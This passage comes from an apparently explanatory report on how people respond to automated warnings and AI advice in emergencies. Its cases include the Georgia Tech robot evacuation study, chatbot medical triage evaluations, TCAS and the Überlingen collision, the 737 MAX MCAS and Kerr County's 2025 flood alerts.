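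Relying more on AI under pressure may have been reasonable. Without AI, the 10-second limit increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error under the same limit was 12.2 points, which was lower than that of experts with no AI and no time limit.

The West Point experiment can't settle the question, because every trial that came with advice had a time limit. A countdown on a screen also reproduces only part of the pressure of an emergency. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting rather than by a time limit on each one. An emergency manager may also be tired, afraid for people she knows and taking calls from the mayor. On the *Vincennes*, extreme stress apparently led the crew to trust the computer less.

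### From experiments to real emergencies

None of these experiments tested an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a town. Students and cadets lose nothing by following a wrong prompt in a simulator, so they may take less care than an official would. The pathologists knew their subject, but they worked online, without the patient's history, and no treatment depended on their answers.

Experiments can also make people look more careful than they would be at work. Researchers need many wrong recommendations to get usable results, and in the West Point study about half the advice was wrong. Participants who keep seeing bad advice have a reason to check it. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore defer more to an advisory system that has been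 right for three years than participants did to the systems in these studies.

Studies of real work suggest smaller effects than simulator studies do. The Copenhagen alerts changed dispatchers' behavior little, if at all, and in the American bail trials, a risk score changed how often judges agreed with its recommendation by only about six percentage points. But dispatchers and bail judges handle the same kind of case every day and had formed their own habits before the software arrived. The students in the 1999 study saw 100 events in just over an hour, whereas a county official may order one major evacuation in a career. That is too few to learn how often the system's advice is right or to develop much judgment of her own to weigh against it.

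## How the public responds to automated warnings and chatbot advice

A resident who gets a warning on her phone has even less to guide her than a county official. She usually has no training, no gauge readings and no colleague to ask, and an earthquake alert may give her only seconds to act. But she doesn't need anyone's approval to act, and she can ignore a warning without explaining why.

Emergency planners worry that the public will follow bad advice because it comes from a machine, or ignore good advice because earlier warnings were wrong. The best-known evidence that people follow bad advice from machines comes from a staged fire at Georgia Tech.

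### The evacuation robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it fail. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, most of them students, did not know the purpose of the study. Each followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then completed a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

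While the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in another direction and had exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly. Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory tests of different failures. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that, of all 42 people, the 13 whose robot had not failed all followed it, and 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed "followed or stood by" it. The second figure may overstate how many people took the robot's advice, because it counts standing beside the robot in a smoky hallway as well as following it. Volunteers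 questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, but some still followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The samples are small. All 13 people followed a robot they had just seen get lost, but that result is statistically compatible with any true rate above about 75%, although even 75% would be high.

### The limits of a staged fire

Ethics rules prevented the researchers from putting anyone in real danger, and some volunteers seem to have realized this. Wagner and colleagues report that several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, while others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. A person who assumes that a university will keep him safe can follow a robot out of curiosity or politeness. The researchers had also asked everyone to follow the robot at the start, and some may have thought the request still applied.

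It is also unclear whether following the robot meant trusting it. Many volunteers did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot, so they never compared the two. When the researchers asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that these volunteers inferred their trust from their own behavior. The distinction hardly matters to a building manager, because a robot that points the wrong way is dangerous whether people follow it out of trust or because they notice nothing else.

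The same researchers got very different results online. Participants moved through a virtual maze and, in the emergency version, had 30 seconds to find the exit and "survive". After the robot failed once, the share who chose to follow it fell by 50%. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may increase trust in a faulty robot, and that people may shift responsibility onto it. That explanation is less convincing if many volunteers in the smoke didn't feel endangered. A simpler possibility is that people online thought about the choice because they were asked outright whether they wanted the robot's help.

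The robot's physical presence may matter too. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. If presence explains much of the Georgia Tech result, the result is weak evidence of how people respond to alerts on a phone.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with a real robot, smoke and an earlier failure. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) observed 14 people in a physical evacuation, but they aimed to predict how evacuees move. Wagner was also on that team. His group has also used virtual reality, partly because running such experiments in person is "a daunting task", according to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022).

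Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of the people identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of those 15 let it in anyway.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent the public a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning reached phones at 8:07 and interrupted local television, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert*. By 8:19 Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, had tweeted that it was a false alarm.

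Many people seem to have spent those minutes checking whether the alert was real. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Georgia, surveyed people about the alert and found that they first looked for confirmation in the news and on social media. Researchers call this "social milling". DeYoung recruited volunteers through social media and email, so her survey probably overrepresents people who would turn to social media in a crisis.

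*Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat* sorts tweets about the alert by theme, including not knowing where to shelter and mistrust. One person asked how anybody could believe the next missile warning after this "grave mistake". In a separate study of more than a million tweets, researchers at UC Irvine found that for many people the anxiety lasted for days after officials withdrew the alert.

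Looking for confirmation of the missile alert did no harm in Hawaii because there was no missile. If there had been one, the minutes people spent checking would have left them less time to reach shelter.

### Google's missed warning in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system detects shaking from the motion of many phones, then warns people the slower seismic waves have not yet reached. A "Take Action" alert covers the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. A "Be Aware" alert, meant for light shaking, does not override Do Not Disturb.

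The first of two major earthquakes struck south-east Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, when many people were asleep. Together, the earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google could have sent Take Action alerts to ten million people, giving them up to 35 seconds to find safety, but it sent only 469. Another half a million people got a quieter alert, which was unlikely to wake anyone.

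Google's system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, when it was 7.8. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the earthquake released roughly 20,000 to 90,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, later that day, and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts for it.

There seems to be no published measurement of how the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey affected behavior or trust. BBC reporters spent months looking for someone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake and found nobody. Google initially told them that the system had "performed well", and its researchers explained the problem in detail only about two years later. Everyone in Hawaii knew within the hour that the missile alert was false, but someone in Turkey who received no alert might never have learned that one should have been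 sent. Public anger is therefore a poor guide to whether false alarms or missed alerts are more common or do more harm.

Governments may also rely too much on Google's earthquake alerts. Harold Tobin, who directs an earthquake monitoring network in the Pacific Northwest, asked whether some places might decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". Google says its alerts supplement national systems and do not replace them.

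After Google's researchers changed the algorithm, they simulated the first earthquake again, and the system generated ten million Take Action alerts. This is weak evidence that the change works, because they already knew the right answer. Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* also gives figures for real earthquakes. In a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Philippines in November 2023, the first alert went out 18.3 seconds after the earthquake began, and people near the epicenter got up to 15 seconds of warning. But an earthquake of that size doesn't test whether the system can now recognize a magnitude 7.8. The BBC asked how the system had performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake but had received no answer when it published.

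People in Hawaii had time to look for confirmation, but people in Turkey would not have had time even if the system had worked. People who get only 15 or 35 seconds of warning have to decide before the alert arrives whether they will believe it.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Even good detectors of rare events produce many false alarms, so it matters whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. DeYoung says that, according to wider disaster research, they generally don't. University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports her view and a consistent finding from her own survey, in which respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false missile alert may therefore have damaged trust in missile warnings without affecting trust in other types. But respondents may have trusted tsunami warnings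 more all along, and people may not respond to a future alert as they predict.

The angry tweets from Hawaii support the opposite view, but they only show how people felt at the time. Someone who wrote that she would never trust an alert again might still run for shelter at the next one.

Grist reports that before the mudslide that followed the Thomas Fire in Montecito, residents were suffering from what Jeannette Sutton calls "warning fatigue", and some didn't want to evacuate for the second time in a month. The earlier evacuation was for a real fire, so the episode suggests that people were tired of leaving home, not that they had stopped believing the warnings. The county's message was also poor. It told residents in the voluntary evacuation zone to be "prepared to leave immediately" when most of them should already have been leaving, and many thought that leaving was optional.

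People can also believe a warning less and still act on it, because an unnecessary night in a motel is much less harmful than being at home during a flood.

Officials who expect people to stop listening to frequent warnings may hold back ones that are needed. The Associated Press' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026) reports that Kerr County officials were reluctant to "cry wolf" in July 2025 and sent no wireless alerts. It also reports that a Kerrville resident who got warnings about every two hours during the 2026 floods said she preferred too many to too few.

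The evidence gives officials little reason to withhold a justified warning for fear of a false alarm, but it is limited and mostly predates AI-written alerts. Experts told Grist that chatbots could worsen warning fatigue by making it easy to send more alerts, and that people who distrust AI might reject messages they think a machine wrote. They also said it was too early to tell how AI-generated content is affecting trust in government.

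### Chatbots judging medical urgency on their own

People who ask a chatbot about chest pain seek advice that no official has issued. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means treating an emergency as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is the opposite error. Most studies measure these errors by giving a model written cases and grading its answers, with no patient involved.

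In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary for 65% of the cases that people could have safely monitored at home, though it sent none of those to an emergency department.

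The 52% under-triage rate received a lot of attention, but it comes from only four case descriptions, covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses to four other textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction. Pooling both sets lowers the rate to 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The pattern is still worrying, because patients are less likely to recognize an emergency that builds up gradually and need advice about it more.

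Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test's format caused part of the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D and had not allowed it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same four emergency descriptions, without the 16 variations, through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The under-triage rate was 17% in the original format, 21% when the case read like a patient's message but the models still had to pick a letter, and 50% when they could answer that message in their own words.

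Scoring may explain part of that increase. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which the graders put in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many answers also told the patient to check something and go to hospital if it got worse. The effect reversed in another part of the study, which used a different description of an asthma attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter. A single under-triage rate for chatbots therefore means little without the cases and answer format used to measure it.

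Newer models still make triage errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, all three models under-triaged some cases, particularly acute ones, though GPT-5.5 did best on questions about breathing problems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, which generally recognized the cases that needed immediate care.

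A chatbot's confidence doesn't help the user spot a mistake. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 responses and rated their confidence as high in every one. They also rated it as high in about 96% of all answers that had a confidence rating.

### People using chatbots to judge urgency

A model's score comes from giving it a complete case and reading its answer as a doctor would, but patients leave out information and may misread the answer or decide not to follow it.

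In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

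On their own, the models chose the right level of care in 56% of cases on average. People using the models did so in at most about 44% of cases, which was not significantly different from the rate for the group without a chatbot. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

When the models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with users, that fell to between 66% and 73%, partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. Users included a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers, so many had seen a correct suggestion and not used it. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

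Better descriptions of symptoms might not be enough. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to judge the urgency of a real patient's written case, then judge it again after seeing advice based on the whole description, so participants did not have to describe any symptoms themselves. Their accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with advice from ChatGPT, and from 53.2% to 64.5% with advice from Ada, a symptom-assessment app. People can evidently use advice on urgency when it is good and clear, though it is unclear from the trial whether Ada's advantage came from better answers or from the way it presented them.

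Overall accuracy may not reflect a change in the most serious errors. Participants in the ChatGPT group recognized 68.2% of emergencies before they saw its advice and 90.9% afterwards, so their under-triage rate fell from about 32% to 9%. They must also have judged fewer of the less urgent cases correctly. The improvement was not statistically significant, and with about 11 people per case in that group, it probably depends on a few answers.

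| Who judged the emergencies | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health alone, asthma and diabetes cases (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health alone, textbook emergencies (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 0% |
| Six other models alone, original format (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 17% |
| Six other models alone, patient's wording and free-text answers (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 50% |
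| People before seeing ChatGPT's advice (Kopka and colleagues) | 32% |
| The same people after seeing it (Kopka and colleagues) | 9% |

The rows show that people miss many emergencies without any software, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether a chatbot makes patients less safe. Because the rows come from different cases, they are not evidence that people with a chatbot do better than a chatbot alone.

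Neither trial tested a current model. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and Kopka and colleagues in March 2024. Researchers have since tested much newer models alone, but no comparable trial of people using them appears to have been published. A newer model might ask better questions and state its main advice more plainly, which would address both of the losses that Bean and colleagues found. Testing it on written cases won't establish whether it does. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care more often than real people did.

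Participants in both trials also judged written symptoms, without the pain or fear of a real emergency. There is even less evidence from actual patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes only four studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules, not chatbots.

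## Systems that already act without human consent or take precedence

An earthquake alert that arrives 15 seconds before the shaking may leave a resident no time to decide what to do. Some railways avoid this problem by connecting the alert to the trains' brakes. Carmakers and aviation regulators also allow this kind of system precedence for a few urgent tasks.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. The United States made it compulsory at the end of 1993 for civil aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Europe followed from 2000. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes how TCAS works at cruising altitude.

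1. The computer sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and the delay in the reply gives the distance.
2. Every second, it recalculates how long the aircraft have until they are closest to each other.
3. If they are on course to pass too close, it calls out "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before that point.
4. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", usually to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
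5. The pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the maneuver by hand, as guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires.

TCAS suggests one action but does not move the controls, so it reaches only level 4 on the ten-level automation scale. It takes precedence because a rule requires pilots to follow its instructions, though that rule was unclear in 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

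On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
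| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilots push the nose down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

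All 71 people died, although either instruction would have worked by itself. BFU found that the controller acted too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS instead, each aircraft would have moved about 750 feet in 30 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, leaving them some 1,500 feet apart. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and died because the other crew did the opposite, which shows that a system that coordinates two crews can make things worse if only one of them obeys.

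The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The aircraft's operations manual supported him by treating the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization had described the duty to follow a TCAS advisory more clearly in a 1997 letter, but another of its documents left pilots their "best judgement and full authority". BFU listed these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

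The controller had worse information than TCAS. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The work had also cut off the main telephone system, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who could see the danger, called eleven times without getting through. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was to their left. TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, so he could learn of them only from a pilot's radio report, which another aircraft's call drowned out.

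The pilot James Albright (2012) describes an earlier case of the same conflict in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. In January 2001, a trainee controller contradicted TCAS over Japan. The two airliners, with 677 people aboard, missed each other by 35 feet because the pilots saw each other in time.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Until a resolution advisory comes, they must keep following the controller. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, warns that some crews had maneuvered on their own after hearing only "traffic, traffic".

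The BFU argues for the rule on the grounds that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This argument depends on the situation, not on computers being better in general. At night, with half a minute left, a crew can rarely work out another aircraft's path by looking out of the window.

### Trains that brake for earthquakes

An earthquake sends out weak, fast waves followed by stronger, slower ones. A seismometer near the epicenter can therefore detect the earthquake before the worst shaking reaches a distant track. JR East, which runs bullet trains in eastern Japan, had 97 seismometers along its lines and the coast and was adding 30 more (JR East, 2012).

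When a seismometer registers shaking above a set level, the system cuts the power to part of the line, which applies the trains' emergency brakes without anyone having to approve the stop. During the great earthquake of 11 March 2011, a seismometer on the Pacific coast triggered a power cut along about 170 km of track, according to the Government of Japan (2013). The brakes on two trains traveling at about 270 km/h in that section came on about 10 seconds before the tremors arrived. A train at that speed needs much longer than 10 seconds to stop, but both were already slowing down when the tremors reached them. All the passenger trains on the line stopped safely.

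Trains closer to an earthquake get less warning. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2013) describes a test train that was entering Sendai station at about 72 km/h on the same day. Its driver saw the stop signal at the same moment he felt strong shaking, so the signal gave him no advance warning. In 2004 an earthquake in Niigata derailed a bullet train, the first derailment since the service began in 1964, according to Nipponia's *Earthquake warning* (2005).

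JR East later announced an upgrade that would cut the average time between detection and braking from 3.9 seconds to 1.3, the news site Nordot reports. A train at 320 km/h covers about 230 meters in the 2.6 seconds saved, which matches the company's figure for the reduction in stopping distance. A driver who had to read a message and press a button would probably take at least that long.

The train controls of Metrolink, a commuter railway in the Los Angeles area, have been linked to ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, since 2023. According to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in San Diego County halted three Metrolink trains in April 2025.

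ShakeAlert also produces false alarms. On 4 December 2025 it sent phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that the software misinterpreted data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications with the processing centers, a fourth had broken down, and the fifth had picked up local noise. Because three of the sensors shared a communications problem, the five readings were weaker evidence of an earthquake than five independent ones would have been.

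In March 2026 the USGS's automated detection system falsely reported several more earthquakes, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). This time no alarms sounded on phones. A threshold like JR East's, which triggers the brakes at an estimated magnitude of 5.5 or more, would have screened out these errors but not the one in December.

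There seems to be no published rate of needless stops for either railway. But a needless stop usually delays passengers by a few minutes, while a derailment at high speed could kill hundreds. Under the cost-loss rule, a railway should therefore be willing to brake even when an earthquake is unlikely.

### Automatic emergency braking in cars

An emergency braking system uses a camera, radar or both to detect an obstacle ahead. It usually warns the driver first and brakes if the driver doesn't react, often only a second or two before a collision would occur. In most cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator.

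The best evidence on the benefits of automatic emergency braking comes from a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator. The nonprofit research organization MITRE runs the partnership, and its *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) matched data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% across model years 2015 to 2023, and by up to 52% in the newer models.

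Automatic emergency braking designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by 9%, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. This is a much smaller effect than the technology had on rear-end crashes. The car's brakes are the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from detection. A pedestrian is smaller than a car, may be hard to see at night, and can step into the road without warning.

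These figures come from crash records rather than a randomized trial, and carmakers belong to the partnership and supplied data. Still, a 49% gap is hard to explain by differences between drivers.

Much less is known about braking for no reason. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but gives no figures. Police reports can't supply them, because a car that brakes for a shadow and then drives on leaves no record. If the driver behind runs into it, the police may record that driver as the one who failed to stop.

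### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down if it seemed to be pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. It acted without the pilots' consent, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains how it failed.

1. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one.
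2. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilot corrected this with a switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by a fixed amount, however far the stabilizer had already moved.

After several rounds of this, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling back on the control column. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four uncommanded nose-down movements during the six-minute flight.

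The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electric power to the stabilizer, but first they had to recognize the problem while several other warnings were going off. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The same aircraft had malfunctioned on a flight the day before. The Independent reports that a third pilot, traveling in the cockpit as a passenger, helped that crew resolve the problem.

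An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional indicator. After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, and the second crash came four months later.

James Albright worries in *Case Study Lion Air 610* (2019) that blaming the design may obscure the need for better pilot training. Better training might well have saved one or both flights. But the FAA also insisted on changing the software so that it uses both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to recover. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is reason enough for the software to do nothing. The FAA also required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an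 emergency procedure.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command center near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. The story became public only in the 1990s, and much of the detail rests on Petrov's recollections.

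Petrov did not control any missiles but reported his judgment to people who could have ordered a response. They might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. But he had minutes rather than seconds, and he considered things that the satellite system did not take into account. An attack was very unlikely to begin with, and what the system reported did not look like a real attack. If the warning had triggered a launch automatically, nobody could have called the missiles back.

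People can be wrong to reject a computer's output. The crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification and shot down an airliner.

### What separates the cases

The table describes MCAS as it was before the FAA required changes.

| | TCAS | Earthquake braking, Japan | Emergency braking in cars | MCAS | Soviet missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 35 seconds | None to tens of seconds | A second or two | Five seconds between commands | Minutes |
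| Independent sensors | Each aircraft's own equipment | Many seismometers, though one can trigger a stop | Often one or two per car | One | Satellites, with ground radar as a later check |
| Reversibility | High, if done early | High | High, unless another car hits it | Low after repeated commands | None after a launch |
| Task | Climb or descend | Stop trains | Brake | Push the nose down | Detect a nuclear attack |
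| Test record | In US airliners since 1993 | Worked in 2011, but a train derailed in 2004 | Millions of crash reports | Two crashes within five months | New in 1983 |
| Human exit | The pilot flies the maneuver and may refuse if it is unsafe | None before the brakes come on | Steer or accelerate | Cut the power, after diagnosing the fault | An officer judges the warning |

Speed and a narrow task don't distinguish the systems that worked from those that failed, because MCAS, which failed, also had only seconds to act and did only one thing.

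The harder an action is to undo, the more it needs confirmation from a second source that can't fail for the same reason. A train that stops for a false alarm can start again, so one seismometer may be enough to trigger the brakes. Each mistaken MCAS command left the aircraft harder to control, and a mistaken nuclear launch would have been irreversible. By that standard, MCAS had too little confirmation, and the five seismometers in Nevada provided less than they seemed to.

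Being able to overrule a system helps only if the person has time to do so and information the system lacks. Petrov had both. The Tupolev's pilots had a choice, but they followed the instruction of a controller who had less information than TCAS. The Lion Air pilots knew something was wrong, but their manuals and training had not covered MCAS. By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, crews had the FAA's revised procedure, but the pilots still couldn't regain control in time.

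These cases can't show how often the systems fail, because they are well known largely for how they ended. Überlingen is famous because 71 people died, while a collision that TCAS prevents gets little attention. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would have to count every activation, including the needless ones, and every emergency in which the system did nothing. A perfect record can also mislead, because a device that fails one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of working in 20 emergencies in a row.

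The lesson of a single case can also depend on luck. Airlines were allowed to fly for up to ten days with TCAS out of service. If the Boeing's unit had not been working on the night of the Überlingen collision, its crew would probably have stayed level, the controller's late instruction would have kept the two aircraft apart, and the incident would not be widely known.

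## When an automated prompt should prevail over a person

Letting an automated prompt prevail is easiest to defend when the person who should decide is unavailable. Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose 29 feet in three hours at Hunt, in Kerr County, Texas, while the county's top two emergency officials slept. More than 100 people died in the county. In July 2026 the river flooded again, new sirens sounded, and one person died there. The lower death toll may support relying on automated prompts, depending on whether a person or an automated system set off the sirens and how similar the two storms were.

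### Kerr County in July 2025

County Judge Rob Kelly, who headed emergency management, was at a lake house near Austin, and William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator, was at home sick. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that both told legislators they woke at around 5 a.m. or later, after other officials tried to reach them. By then, Kelly said, the water had overtaken Camp Mystic and several other camps. KSAT (2026) reports that, under the county's plan, the senior commissioner should have filled in for the judge, and someone chosen by the judge should have filled in for the coordinator. A legislative investigation found that the coordinator had "no delegate at the watch".

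Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* describes how the National Weather Service's 1:14 a.m. flash-flood warning triggered alerts on phones. No county official had to approve them. More followed at 3:35 and 4:03, some telling people to "move to higher ground now", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). But phone coverage was patchy, some people may have turned alerts off, and others saw them and didn't worry because the area floods often.

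| Time on 4 July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The first flash-flood warning reaches phones |
| 2:52 | A caller on the South Fork reports high water |
| 3:57 | Camp Mystic asks for evacuation |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks the county to alert residents |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves the alert |
| About 5:00 | The alert goes out, by the sheriff's account |
| About 5:30 | The coordinator wakes |

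When a firefighter asked Kerr County to send an alert through CodeRED, its sign-up alert service, a dispatcher told him to "stand by" for a supervisor's approval, according to *Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert* (Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero, 2025). The sheriff testified to a delay shorter than 90 minutes, with approval after one minute and the alert going out 40 minutes later. If he is right, software that skipped the approval would have saved one minute, while software that sent the alert immediately after approval would have saved 40 without overriding anyone.

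An automatic siren would also have needed data to trigger it. Thomas testified that the rain fell in remote areas with few gauges and that he had seen no clear sign of a catastrophe, so he might have held back even if he had been awake. A siren triggered by the gauge at Hunt would not have protected Camp Mystic, which is upstream of the gauge. It could have helped people farther downstream, because the river peaked at Kerrville at about 6:45, almost four hours after it began rising steeply at Hunt.

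A state official had told the coordinator in neighboring Kendall County to be alert for heavy rain overnight and to pay attention to campgrounds. The coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling", stayed in touch with the sheriff's office and opened the emergency operations center at 4 a.m. A county worried that its officials will be asleep when a warning arrives can therefore either automate the decision or pay someone to keep watch overnight.

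### What set off the sirens in July 2026

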